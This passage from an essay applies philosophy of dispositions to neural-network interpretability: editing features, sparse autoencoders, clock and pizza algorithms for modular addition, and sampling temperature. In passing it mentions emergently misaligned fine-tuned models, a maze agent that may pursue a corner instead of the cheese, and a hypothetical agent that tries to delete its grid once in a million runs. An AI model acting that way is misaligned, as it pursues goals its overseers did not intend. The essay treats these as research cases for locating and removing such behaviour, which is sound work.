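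These losses come from deleting a direction in the activations. Deleting the two weights that write feature 1 would instead leave features 2 and 3 reading 1, as before. Feature 2 would also read correctly, rather than 0.5, on inputs that also contain feature 1. So editing the weights is better when researchers can find the right ones, but Nadaf could not find them for emergent misalignment.

The calculation also assumes that a feature is a single direction. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) argues that this assumption gives only a partial understanding of nonlinear networks. If a direction has different effects in different regions of activation space, deleting it might stop a behaviour on some prompts but not on others.

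### Sparse autoencoders

A network's weights do not come with labels for its features. A common way to look for the features is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the first network's activations from a long list of candidate features, only a few of which should be active at a time. For an activation vector $h$, a standard version computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

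and training minimizes

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes activity, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Each column of $W_d$ is a unit vector that gives one feature's direction.

This method separates features by how they occur in the data, which may differ from how the network uses them. Suppose two perpendicular features, each of strength 1, always occur together. Listing them separately adds $2\lambda$ to the penalty. A single feature halfway between them, with strength $\sqrt{2}$, reconstructs both perfectly and adds only about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours the merged feature, even if the original network uses different weights to respond to each one. For example, if the marked cell were also the exit in every grid, the autoencoder might find one feature for both, and that feature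 would not show whether the agent was heading for the mark or the exit.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that these tools only partly separate features. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found no single feature that matched the misbehaviour of a fine-tuned GPT-4o. The error nodes in Ameisen and colleagues' graphs could contain part of a behaviour's basis. Parameter decomposition has not cleanly separated the parts of a language model either.

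There is less evidence about side effects. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace during fine-tuning, the model learned neither the broad misbehaviour nor the narrow bad advice. Losing the narrow advice was a side effect if he meant to prevent only the broad misbehaviour. Side effects can also be hard to see. Duan's compression of Gemma-2-2B damaged features without hurting overall performance. It was not an attempt to remove a behaviour, but an edit meant to remove one could do the same.

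### What would show that two bases are distinct

Suppose again that an agent has learned to go to a red cell or a blue one, depending on its instructions. Researchers could look for one edit to the weights that stops the agent from reaching red cells and another that stops it from reaching blue ones, then measure how each edit affects both behaviours. If the first edit eliminated 95 per cent of the successes with red cells and 3 per cent of those with blue, and the second did the reverse, the two dispositions would have distinct bases, even if every weight in the network contributed to both.

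Researchers would need both edits. The first alone wouldn't rule out that red steering is more delicate, so that any moderate damage would stop it before it stopped blue steering. Neuropsychologists look for double dissociations between patients with different brain injuries for the same reason. The researchers would also have to compare their edits with random edits of the same size, and test them on new grids and on each unrelated task separately. Some prompts should mention both colours, because in the plane with three features, the readings are wrong only when more than one feature is active.

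The result would be harder to interpret if every edit that stopped one behaviour also stopped the other. The two might have the same basis, as copper's conductivities do, or the researchers might not have tried the right edit. In the layer with four neurons, someone who removed only whole neurons would wrongly conclude that no edit could disable the detection of one pair alone. Researchers should also try changing single weights and patterns across many weights before concluding that two behaviours share a basis.

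In this agent, the bases for the two behaviours seem most likely to partly overlap. The agent needs to read the grid and get round walls whichever cell it is going to, so some edits should stop both behaviours, while others should affect only one. The weights for getting round walls would then belong to both bases, just as the weight from feature 1 to neuron 4 belongs to the bases for detecting two different pairs.

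A double dissociation still wouldn't show which goal was active on a particular occasion. To find out, researchers could instruct the agent to visit both cells, in either order, on a grid where both are on the left. They would then remove the pattern of weights for red cells while holding the activity that depends on the blue pattern at its normal level, so that the blue goal couldn't compensate. If the agent's preference for turning left weakened, the red goal contributed to that turn. If the preference also weakened when they repeated the test with the colours reversed, the agent would be like Alice going to her office for both reasons. If they could find no way to change one pattern while holding the other's effects fixed, Ramsey and colleagues might be right about that agent.

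## Different mechanisms for the same behaviour in different training runs

Researchers could train the grid agent again on the same grids from different random starting weights. The second agent might reach the goal cell as reliably as the first even though almost every weight is different. Whether the two agents have the same causal basis depends on how much a basis can vary before it counts as a different one. Philosophers have argued about the same question for fragile objects such as wine glasses and eggshells.

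### One disposition, many structures

The Distinctness Thesis, the second of the *Three theses about dispositions*, is that no disposition is identical to its causal basis. The main argument for it starts from multiple realization, where one disposition has different bases in different things. If fragility were identical both to one object's molecular bonding and to another's crystalline structure, these two different properties would be identical to each other.

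A second argument is meant to cover dispositions that have only one basis. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson assume that the name of a property refers to the same property in every possible world, so if two properties are identical, they could not have been different. But fragility could have had a basis other than the bonding that is its actual basis. They infer that in some possible worlds fragile things lack that bonding, and therefore that fragility is not the bonding in any world. McKitrick replies that the first inference doesn't follow, because the bonding might not have been the basis of fragility even if every fragile thing still had it. She is right about the logic, but this hardly helps anyone who wants to identify fragility with one structure, because actual fragile things differ in structure.

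### Identity theories

David Armstrong nevertheless identified dispositions with their bases. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, brittleness is by definition whatever property plays a certain causal role. A certain microstructure plays that role, so brittleness is that microstructure, but if another property had played the role, brittleness would have been that property. "Brittleness" works like "the mayor", which refers to different people in different towns. This avoids the contradiction, but it means a brittle glass and a brittle bone need not share any property called brittleness.

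Stephen Mumford identifies dispositions with their causal bases only at the level of instances, or tokens. On his view, this glass's fragility is this glass's bonding, that eggshell's fragility is that eggshell's structure, and fragility in general is not identical to either. Prior objected that it is unclear what an instance is if one instance can belong to two different properties. McKitrick raises a similar worry with the example of a scale that signals when a package weighs over 20 pounds. If a package's weighing 21 pounds is the same instance as its weighing over 20, it seems also to be the same instance as its weighing under 30. Its weighing under 30 pounds would then have set off the signal.

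*The Identity Theory* argues that multiple realization is a problem even for identities between tokens. If a vial contains two poisons, each deadly by itself, its deadliness can't be identical both to its containing the first and to its containing the second, because those two properties would then be identical to each other. The deadliness can't be the two poisons together either, because someone immune to the first would still die from the second. A redundant network, in which either of two paths is enough to produce the behaviour, raises the same problem, so restricting the identity theory to tokens doesn't save it.

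Another reply is that fragility is a disjunctive property, that of having the bonding *or* the crystalline structure *or* any of the other bases. David Lewis objected that a disposition is then "too disjunctive and too extrinsic to occupy any causal role", and Jaegwon Kim made a similar complaint about disjunctions of very different properties. McKitrick answers that a disjunctive name doesn't make a property unnatural. For example, "male cat or female cat" just means "cat". Opiates differ in structure, but they form a natural kind because they all bind to the same receptors in the brain. She admits that other disjunctions lack such unity. A thing might provoke an animal by its colour, smell or movement, which have little else in common.

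John Heil doubts that multiple realization ever happens. He thinks "fragile" is an imprecise word for a range of similar properties, each with its own basis. So if two networks seem to do the same thing by different means, we should ask whether the means have something important in common and whether the networks really do the same thing.

### Reordering the hidden units

Networks can differ in their weights in a way that is too trivial to count as multiple realization. Take a network with one input and two hidden units:

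$$y = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

A network has two hidden units. The first has an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 2, and the second has an input weight of −1 and an output weight of 3. If the units swap places and keep their weights, the list of input weights followed by output weights changes from (1, −1, 2, 3) to (−1, 1, 3, 2). Every entry is different, but the network's output is the same for every input, because it sums the units' contributions and the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum.

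A layer with $n$ hidden units has $n!$ possible orders, so if no two units are alike, there are $n!$ weight lists that compute the same function. Each MLP layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and 3,072! has more than 9,000 digits. Nothing makes two training runs with different random starts put their neurons in the same order. With ReLU units, infinitely many other weight lists compute the same function, since doubling a unit's input weights and halving its output weights also leaves the function unchanged.

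This weakens Ramsey, Stich and Garon's comparison of their Networks A and B. They could not match the differences in weights to the one added proposition. But four hidden units can be ordered in 24 ways, so comparing the weights one by one would have revealed little even if the two networks had worked in the same way.

Bases must therefore be classified more coarsely than by their exact weights, just as swapping two silicon atoms doesn't give a glass a different structure. But the classification can't be so coarse that all weights producing the same behaviour count as one basis. Multiple realization would then be impossible by definition, and naming the basis would only restate the disposition. A useful description must specify the parts and how they affect each other.

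### Clocks and pizzas

The best-studied example of different mechanisms for one task is modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add on a clock with 113 hours and found that the models used trigonometry. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this method the clock and describes a second one.

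Both methods begin by placing each number $a$ on a circle. If there are $p$ hours, its position is

$$E_a = (\cos wa, \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

where $k$ is a whole number, or frequency, that the network settles on during training. A clock network uses its attention mechanism to multiply the coordinates of the two inputs, which lets it add their angles:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

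A similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores each candidate answer $c$ by

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos w(a + b - c)$$

which is highest when $c$ is the right answer.

Zhong and colleagues also trained a transformer whose attention was constant, so it couldn't multiply the inputs in this way. It averaged the two points instead. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the result as

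$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2}, \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

This midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line whose angle is half the angle of the answer. The MLP then doubles the angle, and the score becomes

$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a + b - c)$$

On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. Their midpoint is at 15 degrees, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. Doubling the angle gives 30 degrees, the position of 1. This method is called the pizza because the midpoints for each answer fall in a pair of opposite slices.

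The pizza has a weakness that the clock lacks. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 11 and 5, so the midpoint alone cannot distinguish their sums, 2 and 4. Zhong and colleagues used 59 hours, so no two numbers were exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs were still difficult. The network reduced this problem by using several circles with different frequencies. When the researchers kept only one circle, the constant-attention network answered 32.8 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 91.4 per cent with three circles. The clock network scored 100 per cent with its first three circles.

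The evidence that these are different mechanisms is strong. When only one circle was kept, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, while the clock formula explained about 75 per cent. The pizza network's accuracy also fell to zero at certain differences between the two inputs, whereas the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

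Zhong and colleagues mainly compared two architectures, but they also report that small changes to a network's settings or random starting weights could change the method it learned from the same data. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others did not arrange the numbers in circles.

Whether clocks and pizzas have the same disposition depends on what counts as its manifestation. If the manifestation is a right answer, and both networks answer every input pair correctly, they share a disposition that has a different basis in each. Researchers can check this directly, because 59 hours give only 3,481 possible pairs. If the manifestation is the exact set of scores, the dispositions differ, because only the pizza's scores shrink when the inputs are nearly opposite.

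### Whether clocks and pizzas are one algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks and pizzas carry out the same abstract algorithm. They compare this to breadth-first search, a way of exploring a graph, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer implements it with a linked list or a queue.

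The algorithm is an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. In the networks, a neuron with one frequency responds to possible sums that lie close together on that frequency's circle, including the right answer. Other frequencies put different wrong answers next to the right one, so the right answer gets the highest score when the network adds the neurons' contributions.

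McCracken and colleagues also calculated how many frequencies this takes. In their idealized model, each frequency adds one cosine to the score of each candidate answer. If a network with $n$ hours picks $m$ frequencies at random, and

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2 - 2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

then with probability at least $\rho$ the right answer beats every other by more than $\delta m$. For 59 hours, with $\rho = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.1$, five frequencies are enough. For 5,900 hours, nine are enough. When McCracken and colleagues trained clocks, pizzas and ordinary MLPs on a wide range of clock sizes, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of $n$.

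This is the kind of unity McKitrick found in opiates, so "clock or pizza" is not an arbitrary disjunction. Some caution is still sensible, because an earlier attempt to unify such networks failed. It extended the idea of adding angles to networks that combine reorderings of a list, but Stander and colleagues found a different mechanism in networks trained under identical conditions. McCracken and colleagues say their own account fits that mechanism too.

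Even if clocks and pizzas implement the same abstract algorithm, the difference between them still matters to anyone who wants to alter a network. Making a clock's attention constant should break it, since it needs attention to multiply. The same change would do nothing to a pizza whose attention is already constant. The abstract algorithm predicts how many frequencies a network will use, but not how it will respond to this change. So there are two types of basis if the description includes how a network combines its inputs, and one type if it doesn't. A search for a causal basis needs the more detailed description, because combining the inputs is part of how the network produces its answer.

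### When training runs converge

Larger networks sometimes seem to arrive at the same solution independently. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined how language models represent the numbers from 0 to 999. In every model examined, the vectors for these numbers had a repeating pattern with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The pattern appeared in transformers, other kinds of language model, older word vectors and even a plain count of how often each number occurs in text.

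That last result suggests that the pattern may be weak evidence of how a model works. Fu and colleagues trained three networks of about 300 million parameters on the same text, then tested whether a linear probe could read a number's last digit from its vector. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the transformer scored 85 and a modern recurrent network called Gated DeltaNet scored 78. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, scored about 0, although its period-10 pattern was stronger than the transformer's. The pattern shows only that numbers ending in 3, say, have a different average vector from numbers ending in 4. In the LSTM, the vectors for each last digit were so scattered that they overlapped with those for other digits.

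Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition, using two optimizers (methods of adjusting the weights) and two random seeds for each. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the network had to split them into blocks of three digits, so each block of the answer was a sum modulo 1,000, apart from the carry. Both optimizers then produced the same structure, and probes recovered the last digit almost perfectly. When every number fitted into one block, the structure varied with the optimizer and the seed. With the optimizer AdamW, only one of the two seeds produced a network that eventually learned to add pairs it had not trained on.

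Two seeds per condition is a small sample, and a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. Still, the results suggest that training runs develop the same mechanism when a task has few solutions and can develop different ones when it has many.

### Agents that pass the same tests

A network may have many ways to succeed in training. The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied was trained on mazes with cheese near the top-right corner. On those mazes, an agent that goes to the cheese and an agent that goes to the corner could get the same score. If the cheese were then moved, only the first agent would follow it.

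In that case only one of the agents was ever disposed to go to cheese wherever it was, and the tests could not reveal this. Similarly, someone who only ever struck Vetter's two vases hard would think they were equally fragile. Tom McCoy and colleagues reported a case of this kind in 2020. Models from their different fine-tuning runs scored about the same on new examples like their training examples, but their scores diverged on a separate set of examples built differently.

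Two agents that make the same moves on every possible grid might still respond differently to the same ablation or the same further training, as networks using the clock and pizza algorithms should if someone makes their attention constant. These agents share the original disposition but differ in how they are disposed to behave once altered.

Either kind of difference is a problem for a developer who finds the basis of a goal in one agent and then trains a replacement. The causal basis thesis still holds, because the new agent also has some basis for its steering, but an edit that removed the goal from the first agent might do nothing to the second. Haseeb and Tahir found overlap between the important heads of their misaligned models, but this is little reassurance because those models were copies of one original and shared most of their training.

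### What would show true multiple realization

To show that a goal-disposition has different bases in different agents, researchers would first have to establish that the agents share it. They can test every pair of numbers on a 59-hour clock, but they can't test every grid. They would have to work out where the suspected mechanisms should produce different moves and test the agents there. If one agent represents the goal cell and another has four separate mechanisms for four situations, they should behave differently at a river with a boat. The agents would then have two different dispositions with the same name, which Heil suspects is also true of things we call fragile.

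A true case would need different mechanisms that lead agents to the same place. For example, one agent might store the goal cell's row and column, while another stores its direction and distance from the agent. Researchers would have to match up the two agents' hidden units as well as possible, to rule out that the agents differ only in the order of those units. They would then change the stored row in the first agent and the stored direction in the second, and check that each agent heads for the cell specified by its altered values. The different bases should also produce different behaviour if researchers froze the stored values and then moved each agent to another part of the grid. The first agent should still head for the right cell, while the second should head for the wrong one.

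## Whether randomly sampled outputs have a causal basis

A single grid agent can also behave differently from one run to the next, even with the same weights and prompt. The weights fix a probability for every possible next token, and a separate step then draws one at random. If the agent outputs "left" on one run and "right" on the next, nothing in the weights explains the difference, so it may seem that neither output has a causal basis in the network.

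### A basis for a chance

Suppose that only two tokens are possible, "left" with a logit of 2 and "right" with a logit of 0. The softmax function gives

$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^0} \approx 0.88$$

The probabilistic clause in *Three theses about dispositions* requires only that the basis and the stimulus fix the *chance* of the manifestation. The weights seem to meet this condition because, together with the prompt, they fix the chance of "left" at 0.88.

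The same weights are also the basis of a disposition to output "right" with a chance of 0.12. So when the agent outputs "right", its output manifests a disposition with a causal basis. But that basis doesn't explain why the agent output "right" rather than "left" this time, because the weights would have been the same if the agent had sampled "left".

The agent might not output "left" after this prompt, so it isn't true that it *would*. *Minkish dispositions* calls a disposition "minkish" if the thing that has it might not display it when the stimulus occurs, and argues that such cases are entirely familiar.

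Vetter (2011), in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, raises a worry about explaining a disposition to break in terms of the probability of breaking. This seems to describe a disposition to have a high *chance* of breaking, which is not obviously the same thing. The two are hard to separate in a glass, but a language model computes its probabilities before the sampler draws anything, and researchers can read them. The network alone has a surefire disposition to produce the probabilities 0.88 and 0.12, while the network and sampler together have a probabilistic disposition to output "left". Researchers can look for the basis of the surefire disposition without sampling, as Wang and colleagues did when they measured how far one name's logit exceeded another's.

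### Temperature

Samplers usually divide the logits by a number called the temperature, $T$, before applying the softmax function. With two tokens whose logits differ by 2,

$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2/T}}$$

The chance of sampling this token is 0.88 at a temperature of 1, 0.98 at 0.5 and 0.73 at 2. The weights and the prompt are therefore not quite enough to make the chance 0.88, because someone also has to set the temperature to 1. "Temperature zero" means always taking the token with the highest logit.

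The temperature could be part of the stimulus, since whoever runs the agent chooses it along with the prompt. The agent would then have a different disposition for every temperature, just as a vase has a different disposition for every exact force. This is consistent, but people who ask whether the agent heads for the goal cell rarely have one exact temperature in mind.

It seems wrong to include the temperature in the basis. Raising it from 1 to 2 makes "left" less likely without changing the network. The 1982 definition would allow an extrinsic basis like this, but the network does not favour "left" in virtue of the temperature setting.

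The sampling temperature is best treated as what McKitrick calls a background condition. Operators often choose it before any prompt arrives and use it for every prompt, so it is more like the temperature of the room in which someone strikes a glass than like the blow. Anyone who states the chance of an output still has to say which sampling temperature they are assuming.

The line between the setting and the weights is partly conventional. In many networks, the last step multiplies a vector by a table of weights to get the logits. If the network uses that table for nothing else, halving every number in it has the same effect as raising the temperature from 1 to 2, so an engineer could move the setting into the weights without changing any token's probability. However, no temperature above zero changes which token is most likely. The agent's preference for "left" over "right" therefore has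 a basis in the weights at every such setting, even though its size varies.

### Unreliable steps and a reliable goal

If the agent makes each move correctly with a chance of 0.88, its chance of making ten correct moves in a row is $0.88^{10}$, or about 0.28. That is the chance of following one particular path. There may be many paths to the goal cell, so a sampled agent could still have a stable goal.

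Suppose the agent is in a long corridor, ten cells from the goal cell. Wherever it is, it has a 0.88 chance of moving towards the goal and a 0.12 chance of moving away. It gains 0.76 of a cell per move on average, so it arrives after about 13 moves on average, and its chance of arriving within 20 moves is about 0.98. At a temperature of 2, the chance of ten correct moves in a row falls to about 0.04, but the agent still arrives after about 22 moves on average. So the disposition to reach the goal can be nearly surefire even though each step is much less reliable.

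This works because the agent responds to its current position. An agent that had memorised ten moves, and made each with the same reliability, would complete the sequence only 28 per cent of the time and could not correct a mistake. Sampling is therefore a useful test of a goal-disposition, because it keeps putting the agent in positions it would not otherwise have reached. The basis of the goal-disposition must include whatever lets the agent correct its course.

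Whether a mistake can be corrected also depends on the environment. In Sokoban, an agent that had to make ten pushes, each with a 12 per cent chance of making the level unsolvable, would succeed only 28 per cent of the time. Mistakes can persist in text too, because later tokens depend on earlier ones.

### Pseudorandom numbers

The draw is usually not strictly random. Most programs use a pseudorandom generator, which calculates a random-looking sequence of numbers from a starting number called the seed. To choose whether an agent goes left or right, the program might take the next number in the sequence, which lies between 0 and 1, and output "left" if it is below 0.88 and "right" otherwise.

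The same seed always produces the same sequence. The weights, prompt, temperature and seed together determine the output, apart from small variations in the arithmetic. They fully explain why the agent went right this time, but the seed isn't part of the network. The agent's disposition to go left with a probability of 0.88 isn't irreducibly probabilistic, because someone who also knew the seed could predict with certainty which way it would go.

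Whether 0.88 is a real chance depends on whether a deterministic world can contain chances between 0 and 1. Schaffer (2007) argues in *Deterministic Chance?* that every chance in such a world is 0 or 1, because no other value could play the role that chance plays in our thinking.

*Deterministic Chance* (Glynn 2010) sets out three parts of this argument, one of which concerns confidence. David Lewis held that someone who knows an event's chance, and has no information that bypasses it, should be exactly that confident that the event will happen. He thought that history and the laws of nature never count as such information. But in a deterministic world they settle whether the event happens, so someone who knew both should be certain, and the chance must be 0 or 1. Similarly, someone who knew the seed and could do the calculation would be foolish to be only 88 per cent confident of "left".

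An event that has some chance of happening must also be able to happen given the same history and laws. With a seed that leads to "left", the agent cannot output "right" unless something else changes. Finally, the chances must come from the laws, and Schaffer holds that deterministic laws give no chances between 0 and 1.

Glynn replies that not all laws are fundamental. Suppose two pea plants each carry one gene for round peas and one for wrinkled, as well as one for yellow peas and one for green. If the plants are crossed, Mendel's laws give the offspring a 3/16 chance of having round, green peas. If physics is deterministic, the exact arrangement of particles gives the same outcome a chance of 0 or 1. Glynn thinks both figures are correct because chances are relative to a level of description, just as they are relative to a time. He adds that the full physical details provide information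 about the outcome that doesn't come through the higher-level chance, so Lewis's rule about confidence doesn't apply to someone who knows them.

Schaffer could answer that Mendel's rules are not true laws, since the fundamental laws and the exact initial state of the universe already imply every detail of history. Glynn responds that we still could not derive from these what happens in crosses of this *kind*, because physics gives no probabilities for the many arrangements of particles that count as such a cross.

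The seed plays the same part in sampling as the particles do in the peas. Glynn could say that "left" has a chance of 0.88 at the level that includes the weights, prompt and temperature but not the seed. Mendel's laws, however, belong to an established science, whereas a rule about one network's response to one prompt does not. But the softmax rule covers every network that samples this way. It also meets much of what Glynn expects of a law, because it applies to runs nobody has made and researchers can confirm it by sampling repeatedly.

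If Glynn is right, the probabilistic clause of the 1982 definition applies, and the weights are the basis of a 0.88 chance of "left". If Schaffer is right and the computer is deterministic, the chance of "left" on each run is 0 or 1. The 0.88 is then how confident someone should be in "left" without knowing the seed, or the share of seeds that lead to it. The surefire clause applies instead, with the seed as part of the stimulus, so the network has a separate surefire disposition for each seed.

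All of those dispositions depend on the same weights, so researchers would look for the basis in the same place on either view. *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance* predicts that people on Schaffer's side will accept most everyday claims about chance once those claims are reworded, perhaps as claims about "epistemic probability", which concerns what people know. Glynn's view has the advantage of requiring no rewording. Schaffer's argument wouldn't apply to a sampler that took its numbers from physical noise, if the noise was truly indeterministic.

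### Variation at temperature zero

At temperature zero, a model doesn't choose tokens at random, so the same prompt should always produce the same output, but in practice it often doesn't. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, says people often ask why fixing the seed doesn't make a model repeat its answers. Like many others, he had attributed this to rounding combined with the unpredictable order in which a chip's parallel processors finish their work.

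Rounding is part of the cause. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that parallel processing isn't what changes the order. A chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same numbers gets exactly the same answer each time.

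The order of addition changes because servers process several users' requests together in a batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. Other users' requests can therefore change the answer to a prompt, although no information passes from the text of those requests to the answer.

Researchers at Thinking Machines gave a model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace, and 8 with "New York City". When the researchers changed the software so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were the same.

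The weights, prompt and temperature are therefore not strictly sufficient for the output, even without sampling. The order of additions is best treated as another background condition. It matters only when two tokens have almost equal logits, and the weights determine where that happens. If "left" leads by 2 logits, an ordinary rounding error will not make the agent go right.

The frequency of an output at temperature zero also does not measure the network's own probabilities. The two continuations about Feynman presumably had nearly equal logits at the point where they split, so sampling at temperature 1 would have produced them about equally often. But at temperature zero, one was 124 times as common as the other, and the ratio might have been quite different on a server with a different pattern of traffic.

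*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the number and version of the chips also affect outputs. The problem is worst in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering. A small rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain and sometimes a different answer. So if the agent's route changes after an ablation, researchers searching for a causal basis need to check that the route doesn't also change when they rerun the intact agent in a different batch.

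### One output in a million

Suppose that the agent normally goes to the goal cell but tries to delete the grid once in a million runs. Whether this manifests a disposition depends partly on how often a thing must do something to count as disposed to do it. The most useful account here, from Manley and Wasserman's *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008), requires the thing to respond in a suitable proportion of the cases in which the stimulus occurs.

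They use the example of a sturdy concrete block that breaks only if it lands on one particular corner with exactly the right angle and force. The block isn't fragile, because almost any drop leaves it intact. By the same standard, an agent that tries to delete the grid once in a million runs isn't disposed to delete grids.

The account fits sampled networks well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each case specifies everything causally relevant. For a network with a pseudorandom sampler, that includes the seed. Researchers can then count the combinations of prompt and seed that lead to the behaviour without deciding whether there are real chances in a deterministic system.

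Vetter argues that each case must cover the whole course of events, including chance outcomes. If a case were only a type of drop, an object with a 99 per cent chance of breaking in every type of drop would not be certain to break in any of them, so it would not count as fragile.

However, two agents can try to delete the grid in the same proportion of runs and still differ in an important way. One might try every time it gets a certain prompt, which makes up one in a million of its prompts. The other might have a one-in-a-million chance of trying after any prompt. The first agent is like the concrete block in having a surefire disposition with a rare stimulus, and researchers who found the prompt could study the basis of that disposition on every run. No prompt would reliably make the second agent try to delete the grid.

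What counts as a suitable proportion also depends on the context. An operator whose model answers 100 million prompts a day would see a one-in-a-million behaviour about 100 times a day, and might reasonably say that the model is disposed to produce it. But the threshold can't be zero. The softmax function gives every token some probability, so unless the sampler excludes unlikely tokens, a network has some chance of producing any text at all. Vetter quotes John Hawthorne's example of a dropped plate, which has a tiny chance of flying off sideways on some interpretations of quantum mechanics, though few people would say that plates are disposed to do that.

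Even if the agent isn't disposed to delete grids, it is disposed to delete them with a chance of one in a million, and that disposition has a causal basis under the 1982 definition. One in a million can also be much higher than the chance of getting the same output by picking tokens at random. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so picking tokens uniformly at random would produce a given 20-token sentence with a chance of about $10^{-94}$. If GPT-2 produces that sentence once in a million runs, its weights have made the sentence vastly more likely, and it makes sense to ask which weights did so.

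Temperature strongly affects these chances. If there are two possible tokens and one has a logit 13.8 below the other's, the chance of sampling the lower one is about one in a million at a temperature of 1, one in a thousand at 2, and one in a trillion at 0.5. Sampling repeatedly until the behaviour appears is inefficient, since it takes about three million runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a one-in-a-million output even once. For a specific sentence, researchers can instead calculate the probability by multiplying the probabilities that the network gives to each of its tokens in turn.

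A single strange output is weak evidence of a goal, because a goal-disposition has to produce suitable actions across a range of circumstances. But one unlikely token might be followed by a long series of moves that all serve some other outcome. The token is then part of the stimulus for everything after it, and the disposition it triggers could be almost surefire. Researchers can test this by writing the token into the prompt on many different grids and checking whether the agent pursues the same outcome each time. If it does, only the trigger is rare, and they can look for the basis of the behaviour as they would for any other goal.
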